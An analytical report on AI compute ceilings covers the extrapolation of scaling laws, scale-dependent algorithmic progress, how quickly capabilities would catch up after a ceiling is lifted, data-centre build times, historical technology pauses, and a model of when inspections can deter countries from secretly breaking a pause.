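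Despite their label, the compute-independent methods helped less in the larger model. Their combined gain fell from 3.48x to 1.80x when the model grew 2.2-fold, a drop of about half on a log scale. Within each model size, though, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains, unlike in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

The evidence is also thin because all runs stopped after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. One result looks wrong. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower error than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 under the paper's definition, but the paper lists 0.96. If the error figures are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, and the case for scale dependence is stronger than the paper claims.

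Data from released models can't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues describe a model's capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is the capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and better algorithms raise only b. A scale-dependent improvement would raise k. They give the example of compute needs falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, which they lacked the data to test. Their estimates of k for three generations of Llama models don't rise steadily. They are 0.41 for the first, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the last figure, and three families are too few to show a trend.

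### What a ceiling would hide

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would slow the discovery of scale-dependent ideas as well as their use, and that some algorithms might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers who suspect that an idea needs scale not to dismiss it on small tests alone, but a ceiling would prevent them from running the larger test.

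How much this matters depends on the scale at which an idea starts to beat its rivals. If the fitted curves are extended downwards, the Transformer and the LSTM break even at around 5 × 10^12 FLOP, so the Transformer was ahead throughout the range of the experiments. Sanderson and colleagues cite other work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales, so the break-even point may be higher for some tasks. Forethought estimates that the sizing correction breaks even at about 10^20 FLOP. Both points are far below 10^24 FLOP, so a lab working under the draft treaty's ceiling would have found both ideas, although a cap of 10^20 FLOP might have hidden the sizing correction. Nobody has yet measured an idea that breaks even only above 10^24 FLOP.

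Such an idea would look bad in most of the tests a capped lab could do. Suppose its gain doubles with every tenfold rise in compute and reaches 1x at 10^24 FLOP. It would score 0.5x at 10^23 and 0.25x at 10^22, so a researcher with one result at 10^22 would see a method that wastes three-quarters of its compute. A researcher with results at several sizes would see the gain doubling each time and could extrapolate. The Transformer experiments show that this can take little compute, since runs a millionth the size of the ceiling or smaller were enough to detect the steeper slope. But that team already knew which design had won. Looking for a slope in hundreds of unproven ideas would take many more runs, and an idea's slope might flatten before its gain passed 1x.

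### What the end of a ceiling would release

If researchers kept an idea until the ceiling ended, or found it late, it would have more effect then than it would have had earlier. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that is worth 3x today but might be worth 100x if it were discovered after training runs had grown. If a new idea broke even at 10^24 FLOP and its advantage then grew with compute as fast as the early Transformer's did over the LSTM, it would be worth about 8x in a first unrestricted run of 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The 7x that the worked example assumed for its one scale-dependent idea is therefore already close to the best-documented case.

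Larger runs would also make missed ideas easier to find. Forethought considers what would happen if nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat the LSTM by perhaps 100x, instead of the 1,000x a well-built one would reach, and that gain would be too large to mistake for noise. Once a ceiling ended, researchers might therefore soon find ideas it had hidden, even though those ideas were never in the backlog. They would probably come too late for the first large run, because researchers would still have to invent or revisit them and then work out good settings.

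The historical record suggests that ideas whose value shows only at large scale are rare. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found two large scale-dependent changes between 2012 and 2023, or three if mixture-of-experts designs are included. That is about one every four to five years, in a period when developers could keep increasing the size of their runs. Commenters on the paper drew opposite lessons from this. One thought software progress would be slow without more hardware, since only two ideas had mattered much, while another asked what a third idea might do.

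Reinforcement learning is plausibly a third example. It rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought cites work in which reinforcement learning improves small models much less than large ones, and thinks it rather likely that the method depends strongly on scale. No one has measured how its gain varies with compute, partly because it comes at the end of a long training process in which many other things vary.

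## How well do scaling laws fitted under a ceiling predict larger models?

A backlog contains scaling laws as well as ideas. A lab that knows how error falls with compute can choose the size of its first unrestricted model, and estimate how good it will be, using only runs below the ceiling. Researchers have tested such estimates many times since 2020, with one expensive failure and a growing number of accurate forecasts. Most of the accurate forecasts predicted a model's error rather than what it can do.

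### Fitting a law and using it

To plan a run, a lab has to split its compute between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor on the loss, the second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from training on too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget C a larger model trains on less text, and the loss is lowest at an intermediate size. That size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). At that size, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

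The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. It then adjusted the five constants until the formula came as close as possible to the measured losses, giving little weight to outliers. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data, fitted the formula again and disputed the original confidence intervals. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list both sets of constants:

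| Fit | A | B | α | β | E | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.693 | 0.155 |
| Refitted | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.817 | 0.178 |

Suppose a lab trusts the refitted constants and has a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Its best model under that ceiling has 96 billion parameters, is trained on 1.7 trillion tokens and reaches a loss of 1.960, which is 0.143 above the floor. Its first unrestricted run uses 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier worked example, or 625 times as much compute. The lab would expect the loss above the floor to shrink by a factor of 625^0.178, or 3.15, to 0.045. It would therefore build a model with 2.6 trillion parameters, train it on 40 trillion tokens and expect a loss of 1.862.

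The original constants, fitted to the same experiments, give a different plan:

| Compute (FLOP) | Best size, original | Best size, refitted | Loss, original | Loss, refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^21 | 2.2 billion | 2.8 billion | 2.295 | 2.305 |
| 10^24 | 52 billion | 96 billion | 1.900 | 1.960 |
| 6.25 × 10^26 | 980 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.769 | 1.862 |

The two fits nearly agree at 10^21 FLOP, which is inside the range of the experiments. At 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP, the original constants predict a loss of 1.769, but under the refitted constants no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.817. The disagreement about model size matters less. If the refitted constants are right and the lab builds the 980-billion-parameter model, it could have reached the same loss with 28% less compute.

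The effect of an error in γ also grows with the distance of the extrapolation. If the true exponent is a tenth smaller than the fitted one, a 625-fold larger run reaches only the loss that the lab expected from a run 625^0.9, or about 330, times larger, which is a shortfall of a factor of 1.9. The factor would be 1.26 for a tenfold extrapolation and 2.5 for a ten-thousandfold one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) states more generally that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. It adds that an uncertain floor makes the forecast less certain still, and that a change in the optimizer or the data can alter the curve.

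### The rule that made models too big

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed the first influential rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along nearly straight lines on logarithmic plots. They concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on less than twice as much text.

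Other developers built models of this kind. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing had 530 billion, and all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5. For Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, their fits gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same compute as Gopher, it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

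The Chinchilla team chose the model's size by extrapolating from small runs. In one of its three analyses, the largest fixed budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Gopher's was nearly 200 times larger. But the team tested the extrapolation on only one pair of large models and acknowledged that it had no tests at intermediate scales. It also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, in which case even its corrected rule would recommend models that are somewhat too big.

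### Why the first rule was wrong

Two papers from 2024 explain the error. Pearce and Song begin with the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted parameters, partly because this made their curves cleaner. The omission matters little in a large model but a lot in a small one. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 billion other parameters has only about 5% more in total, while one with 10 million has 20 million in total and one with 1 million has 5.7 million. As compute rises and models get larger, the counted parameters therefore grow faster than the total, which makes models seem to need to grow faster with compute than they do.

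Pearce and Song checked this by assuming the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulating 20 models in Kaplan's size range and counting parameters as Kaplan had. The apparent exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five real models with at most 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.49, depending only on how they counted parameters.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it step by step. The table shows the exponent for the best model size on one of their two datasets.

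| Setup | Exponent |
| --- | --- |
| As in Kaplan's study | 0.835 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Drop the decay, but tune other settings for each model size | 0.497 |

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was as much text as the ideal run would have used altogether. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warm-up, so the amount of text a run needs appeared to grow slowly with compute. Small models also took only a few hundred training steps, because every model size used the same amount of text per step.

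Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan's rule and attributed its error to the learning-rate schedule, but both 2024 papers found that the schedule made little difference.

In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's small runs, the power law with the wrong exponent had an R² of 0.999, meaning that it explained almost all the variation. A lab under a ceiling therefore can't assume that a law is sound because it fits well. Kaplan's formula for loss also has no floor. It predicts a loss of about 1.2 for a run of 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the floor of roughly 1.7 to 2.0 that later studies estimated for web text.

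However, Porian and colleagues corrected the rule without large models. Their largest regular budget was 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and each scaling experiment with a constant learning rate used 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP in total. Yet the corrected law, extrapolated about 23,000-fold to Chinchilla's budget, predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would not have prevented this work. But Hoffmann and colleagues had already published the answer, so Porian and colleagues knew when to stop looking for mistakes.

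### What the mistake cost

Gundlach and colleagues derive how many times more compute a developer needs under Kaplan's rule than under Chinchilla's to reach the same loss, assuming that the Chinchilla formula is true. Their equation gives these factors:

| Run (FLOP) | Compute needed with Kaplan's rule, relative to Chinchilla's |
| --- | --- |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7 |
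| 10^24 | 18 |
| 10^25 | 46 |

Following the rule wasted no compute around 10^19 FLOP, where Kaplan and colleagues did much of their work, which helps explain why nobody noticed the problem. Developers wasted less compute than the table suggests because they didn't follow the rule fully. At GPT-3's compute, the rule recommends about 500 billion parameters, nearly three times what GPT-3 had. Applying the two fitted versions of the Chinchilla formula to published model sizes suggests that Gopher used two to three times more compute than it needed, and Megatron-Turing three to five times.

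In the table, a run 625 times larger than 10^19 FLOP would have wasted about two-thirds of its compute. If a capped lab's scaling law were equally wrong, its first large run would be only as effective as a well-planned run a third the size. In the worked example, that would cut the step in effective compute from 4,300-fold to roughly 1,400-fold, which is still a large jump.

### Forecasts that came true

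In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta said that it had fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 10^22 FLOP and used it to choose a size of 405 billion parameters for a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both extrapolations were larger than the 625-fold step, and both worked well enough to produce leading models. But the companies published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders could not check how the forecasts had been made.

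FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained on budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin, an open project, used the smaller models to forecast the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, and registered the forecast before the run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, and the experiments behind it used 1/300 as much compute as the run.

A small percentage error in predicted loss can correspond to a large error in compute. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP has a loss of about 2.03, only 0.21 above the floor that the curve approaches as compute grows. An error of 0.2% in the total loss is therefore equivalent to misjudging the run's compute by about 10%, an error of 0.5% to misjudging it by a factor of 1.3, and an error of 2.7% to misjudging it by a factor of three to five.

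By that measure, the choice of formula matters a good deal. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a more flexible law called Farseer and tests it on models beyond the fitted range, including one with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times larger than any used in the fit. Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another refinement, which predicted the most distant runs only slightly better than the Chinchilla formula when both were fitted to a full grid of runs. When both were fitted to a sparser selection, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times larger.

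*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) is less convincing. It fits a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, predicts the loss of models up to 20 times larger, and says the law "transfers cleanly". The typical error is about 8% of the loss, although the tests include runs that repeat the same text up to 64 times. At 10^23 FLOP, an 8% error would equal three-quarters of the loss above the floor.

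There is little public evidence on how well scaling laws predict mixture-of-experts models, the design that many developers now use. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and that the finished model had a lower loss. For someone worried about a sudden jump, this error is in the wrong direction, since the model turned out better than its developers expected. Both Marin forecasts were for runs a tenth the size of the draft treaty's ceiling.

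### What a capped lab would need to get right

The failures suggest some precautions, most of them feasible under a ceiling. One is to tune each model carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per scale produced no usable law, 64 produced a visible but imprecise one, and 256 produced an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune, as only 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and they recommend using small runs mainly to learn which design improves faster with scale.

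This result matters most for a very tight ceiling. At 10^24 FLOP, a lab could train models with tens of billions of parameters, which are far less sensitive.

The fitted runs also need to vary the ratio of text to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that all had a compute-optimal ratio, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. Developers now train on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so a lab that studied only that rule's ratio would be extrapolating even without raising the compute.

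Labs must also extrapolate training settings, such as the learning rate, to larger models. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the usual straight-line rule for the learning rate holds only locally, and that errors in extrapolating it increase the compute needed for training. Extrapolating to longer runs worked better than extrapolating to larger models. Methods such as muP, which carry settings from small models to large ones, may reduce this problem. A lab that changes its training data must also predict how the change affects loss. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* finds that simple formulas relate the losses of models trained on different datasets, and that these formulas held at 20 times the largest compute used to fit them.

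### Predicting abilities

Regulators and developers care less about a model's loss than about whether it can write working code or help design a weapon, and those abilities don't always improve smoothly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described as "emergent" those abilities that were absent in small models but present in larger ones. If such jumps are common, a lab could perfectly predict the loss of its first model trained without the ceiling and still fail to predict what the model can do.

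In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If a task has 20 steps and earns credit only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the task 1% of the time. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. The score stays near zero and then shoots up, even though the underlying skill improves gradually. Giving credit for each step makes the gradual improvement visible.

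Lourie and colleagues' review of the literature suggests that both sides were partly right. Better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. Some tasks get worse with scale, and others get worse and then better. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that no single type of formula seems to cover all the ways task performance changes with scale.

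Researchers have made more progress by relating abilities to loss instead of compute. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 result that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes, settings or architectures differ. *Predict before you train* (2026) finds a similar pattern in particle physics, where lower pretraining loss was associated with better results on two tasks across 141 models. The paper cautions that this need not hold for arbitrary new questions.

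This link is less useful to a capped lab than it seems. It predicts a new model's abilities from those of older models with the same loss, but the first large model after a ceiling has a lower loss than any earlier model. In the worked extrapolation, its loss is 1.862, compared with 1.960 under the ceiling. Better methods found under the ceiling would narrow the gap by lowering the loss of capped models. The link also covers only pretraining on fixed data, not the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

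Direct forecasts of test scores work over limited increases in compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below three percentage points. But it excluded runs that scored less than five points above random guessing, because those results were too noisy. So this method can't forecast performance on a dangerous task if every model trained under the ceiling scores at chance.

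*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on its benchmark, forecasts of how often a model solves a problem were useful only if the largest fitted run was within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For forecasts of success within 10,000 attempts, the limit was a factor of about 30. The 625-fold step in the worked example exceeds both limits. Other forecasts have reached further. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems from runs with at most a thousandth of its compute. FriendliAI reports that Marin uses a two-step method to forecast results on three standard benchmarks, but doesn't report how accurate those forecasts were. OpenAI also reported a test on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

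### Skipping the intermediate runs

A developer leaving a ceiling could go straight from 10^24 to 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP if its scaling law were sound. If the law were flawed, the developer might build a model of the wrong size or train it with the wrong settings, and waste half to two-thirds of its compute, or the whole run if training became unstable. It could find out before the run ended, because *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training, or after about 24 days of a 73-day run.

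The developer could also check the scaling law with smaller runs first. At the speed assumed earlier for 100,000 H100 chips, runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would take about 13 days together and use 18% as much compute as the large run. If chips are plentiful, a perfect scaling law would save the developer about two weeks. It would be much more useful to someone with few chips, or to someone evading the ceiling who wants to avoid extra runs that inspectors might notice.

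The need to forecast abilities is a stronger reason not to skip intermediate runs. If the factor-of-100 limit applies more widely, a developer that wanted to forecast the large model's test scores would need at least one run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 18 hours at the same speed.

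## How quickly would capabilities rise once a ceiling is lifted or evaded?

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a lab stops making larger training runs for a while and then resumes. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab returns to that curve as soon as the rules allow. In the second, progress restarts at its old rate from where it stopped, so the lab stays permanently behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between and doesn't claim to know where.

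The worked example assumed the first model, so its first unrestricted run reached the level of the world without a ceiling. Under the second model, effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year from its capped level and take three years to reach that level, so the ceiling would delay capabilities without causing a jump. The choice of model also matters to a leading lab that pauses alone, because under the second model it loses its lead month by month.

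### Faster, but still late

A model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) falls between the two. In it, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The lab's chip stock doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every twelve months. A lab that pauses therefore restarts with faster research but the same amount of work left to do.

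Suppose the lab pauses at the start for P months. The paper's formula gives the month in which it finishes:

T = 12 × log₂(2^(18/12) + 2^(P/12) − 1)

The first term in the brackets is the research capacity the lab would have reached after 18 uninterrupted months, starting from a capacity of 1. The other two terms are the growth in capacity that went unused during the pause, which the lab has to make up at the end.

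| Length of pause | Time to finish after restarting | Delay compared with no pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 48 months | 1.9 months | 31.9 months |

After a four-year pause, the lab moves nearly ten times as fast as one that never stopped, but it finishes 32 months later. This differs from the worked example because there one large run turns stored compute directly into capability, whereas here compute only speeds up research, which still takes time. This pause also stops all capability research, so no backlog of ideas builds up.

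AI Impacts poses two questions whose answers would help to choose between these pictures. The first is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the 2018 run would have been equivalent to a run four years later with about 1/80 of the compute. The second is whether a lab could do a 10^28 FLOP run quickly today without wasting most of the compute. At one extreme, more spending would raise capability at any scale, while at the other, spending on runs much larger than any past one would achieve almost nothing.

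Feedback loops make full catch-up less likely. Better models bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, and AI tools speed up research. A lab that has spent four years with weaker models would have had less of each. Alarming capabilities could instead slow progress by turning the public or governments against AI, but AI Impacts thinks the loops speed up progress on balance. Since its post appeared in 2023, AI agents have begun to do a good deal of research, so a ceiling that held them back would probably set a lab back more now than it would have then.

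AI Impacts argues that fast catch-up is worse than steady progress because safety researchers, governments and auditors would have less time to adapt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a reason to doubt this, since a lab that moves quickly through the dangerous levels spends fewer months holding each dangerous model. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%, even if safety research achieves nothing. But a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the lab then waits with a more dangerous model. The result assumes that the danger of each advance is proportional to its speed. If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up could add risk, which the paper identifies as the usual worry about overhang.

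### What a developer needs besides ideas

The first unrestricted run in the worked example uses 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100 chips about 73 days. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 chips at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion.

According to Epoch AI, buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year, while investing $3 billion requires building a data centre, which takes one to two years. Investing $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large data centre or a power plant, which takes two to three years.

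Estimates of build times for the largest sites vary. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that they go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for sites of around a gigawatt. Differing definitions explain part of the spread, since a site can start operating long before it reaches full power. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* dates each milestone to the earliest point a site is expected to have reached it, so its timelines are more likely to be too short than too long.

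Getting power to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, while the wait for power averages four years, a figure from the property firm JLL. The builders of the largest sites evidently get power faster than the average applicant.

The fastest known case is xAI's Colossus. The investment firm BOND reports, citing the company, that xAI got it running in 122 days in 2024, after being told to expect 24 months. But xAI started with a former factory in Memphis, so the case doesn't show how fast a company can develop an empty site.

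The table lists the steps for the run in the example. The last column shows which ones a lab could complete before the ceiling ends.

| Step | Time needed | Possible under the ceiling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy chips | About half a year | Yes |
| Build a data centre | One to two years | Yes |
| Connect it to power | Four years on average in the US | Yes |
| Gather training text | Unknown | Yes |
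| Test runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | About two weeks, plus any repairs | No |
| The large run | About 73 days | No |
| Further training and safety tests | Unknown | No |

A lab that had prepared everything it could in advance would need about three months for the test runs and the large run. Fixing a failed method has usually taken weeks or months, so half a year is a reasonable guess for a prepared lab, not counting safety tests. A lab without a suitable data centre would need at least one to two years more, and by then much of the jump would look like ordinary growth.

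A shortage of training text is unlikely to be the obstacle. The large run would need about 40 trillion or 106 trillion tokens, depending on which version of the Chinchilla formula is right. DeepSeek-V4 was already trained on 33 trillion, and a ceiling on training runs doesn't stop anyone from collecting more text.

Staff experience is harder to preserve. After four years under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, no one at a lab would have recent experience of keeping a very large training run going for months. Engineers could still practise some of the work, because short tests on many chips use little compute, but they could not practise handling problems that appear only after weeks of training. Some of the people who had handled such problems before would have left.

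Getting the chips is the step a lab is most likely to have already taken, because a ceiling on training runs doesn't stop it from buying chips to serve customers. In Gan's model, which uses the same assumptions about compute as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. A company with a million chips serving customers could switch a tenth of them to the large run for 73 days. It would lose some revenue, but it wouldn't have to wait for construction.

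Chips that serve customers can be used for a large training run only if enough of them are close together and connected by a fast network. Serving customers requires neither, since a finished model may need only a few chips. A company that expected the ceiling to end could still build its customer data centres to suit a large training run, at some extra cost.

### Did other technologies catch up after a pause?

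The post mentioned earlier, which looked for examples of overhang in other technologies, concludes that there are none. Its author went through several hundred graphs of technical progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies. He or she looked for a clear trend interrupted by an outside cause, followed by rapid progress back to the trend because some important input had kept improving.

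The closest match was the land speed record. No one set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Over the next two years the record rose extremely fast. The Second World War caused the pause by moving industry to other work, but it also produced the jet engine. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Even so, the record didn't quite return to its old trend, and another pause followed. Few people spend much money on building the fastest car in the world, so someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

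Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also paused and then surged, but the causes were internal to the technologies. For example, one generation of optical cable needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain.

Alcohol seemed a promising test, because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. The author found no usable data on production costs before and after the ban, but consumption was lower after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

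The post offers three explanations for the lack of examples. Governments seldom remove a ban completely. For example, biologists halted all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. A ban also drives away investors and staff, and while the money might return quickly, the staff would take longer. Finally, a ban on a technology reduces demand for its inputs, so those improve more slowly too.

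Some commenters thought the examples in the post supported the opposite conclusion. One pointed to nuclear power, where engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The commenter expected looser rules to bring slow growth while the industry rebuilt, then faster growth, but not enough to reach where it would have been under looser rules all along.

Another commenter proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a comparison. Under it, the main naval powers limited their battleships between the wars. The treaty ended in 1936, and by the commenter's count American aircraft carriers increased about eightfold during the Second World War. The US Navy's total tonnage rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945. This resembles what people fear from a compute ceiling, since aircraft kept improving while the treaty held back battleships.

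The post's author looked into the case and was not persuaded. The tonnage data seemed to show an overhang for the United States, and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The figures also mixed warships with support ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The size of a navy depends mainly on how much a country wants to spend, and a war had begun. Another commenter agreed that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties.

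The survey is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because most of the technologies never went through a pause with an outside cause and so couldn't have shown catch-up growth afterwards. The post doesn't give the number that did. Only the land speed record combined such a pause with faster growth, and that one partial success would be stronger evidence for catch-up growth if only a handful of technologies had such pauses than if hundreds did.

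The three explanations also fit a complete ban better than a compute ceiling. Under a ceiling, labs would still sell AI services, employ researchers and buy chips, so talent and investment would be less likely to leave and the inputs would keep improving. The survey is better evidence about how bans end. If governments usually replace a ban with milder rules, the sudden lifting that a jump requires is less likely.

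### Chip export controls as a partial test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can get, not the size of any one run, so developers don't build up a large stock of idle chips. The controls also give them a reason to find efficient methods and test them at modest scale. If the controls ended, it would be easier to separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of stored hardware than it would be after a compute ceiling was lifted.

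The lifting of US export controls on chips has hardly begun to test how quickly capabilities rise once a ceiling is removed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove the controls on its chips, but it mentions this only in passing, in an argument about treaties, and gives no dates or quantities. Forethought also describes China as well behind the United States in compute. A November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre, which Epoch AI lists, still has "China's compute gap" in its title.

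The best documented example is DeepSeek. Its V4 model used roughly three times as much compute as V3, and at least some of the company's ideas carried over from smaller runs. But a threefold increase is much smaller than the 625-fold step in the worked example, and it isn't clear that looser controls contributed to the increase.

### How long would it take to evade a ceiling?

A developer that breaks a ceiling while others obey it has most of the same needs, but must meet them without attracting attention. AI Impacts notes that monitoring all runs above 10^26 FLOP is much easier than monitoring all runs above 10^20, and that monitoring at a given threshold gets harder as the world's total compute grows, unless the methods improve too. If only one country has a ceiling, its labs might move abroad or fall behind foreign ones, and either could push the government to repeal it suddenly.

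Gan models two countries that agree to pause, with one about six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, two things move it forward. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already done. Gan assumes that learning from the leader closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month:

speed of the follower = its own research + 0.106 × gap

On a scale where 1 is the whole distance to AI that surpasses human experts, the follower starts 0.058 behind the leader. At first it gains about 0.0062 a month by learning from the leader and about 0.0014 from its own research. It catches up in 12 months, though at its initial pace it would take less than eight. It slows down because it has less to learn as the gap narrows, and its own research doesn't speed up enough to compensate as its compute grows.

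Two years into the pause, both countries have 16 times as many chips and can do research four times as fast. Neither country's capability has changed, so the gap between them is the same. But the follower's own research now starts at about 0.0056 a month, and the follower catches up in 5.74 months. The time the leader has to notice and respond has halved.

Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for inspections. A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race openly, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff for keeping to the pause.

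As the response time shrinks, inspections have to become more frequent to keep the chance of detection at 32%, so their cost rises. After 18.9 months of the pause, the response time falls below 6.89 months, and inspections cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Can cooperation continue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | Yes |
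| 6 | 10.3 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No |

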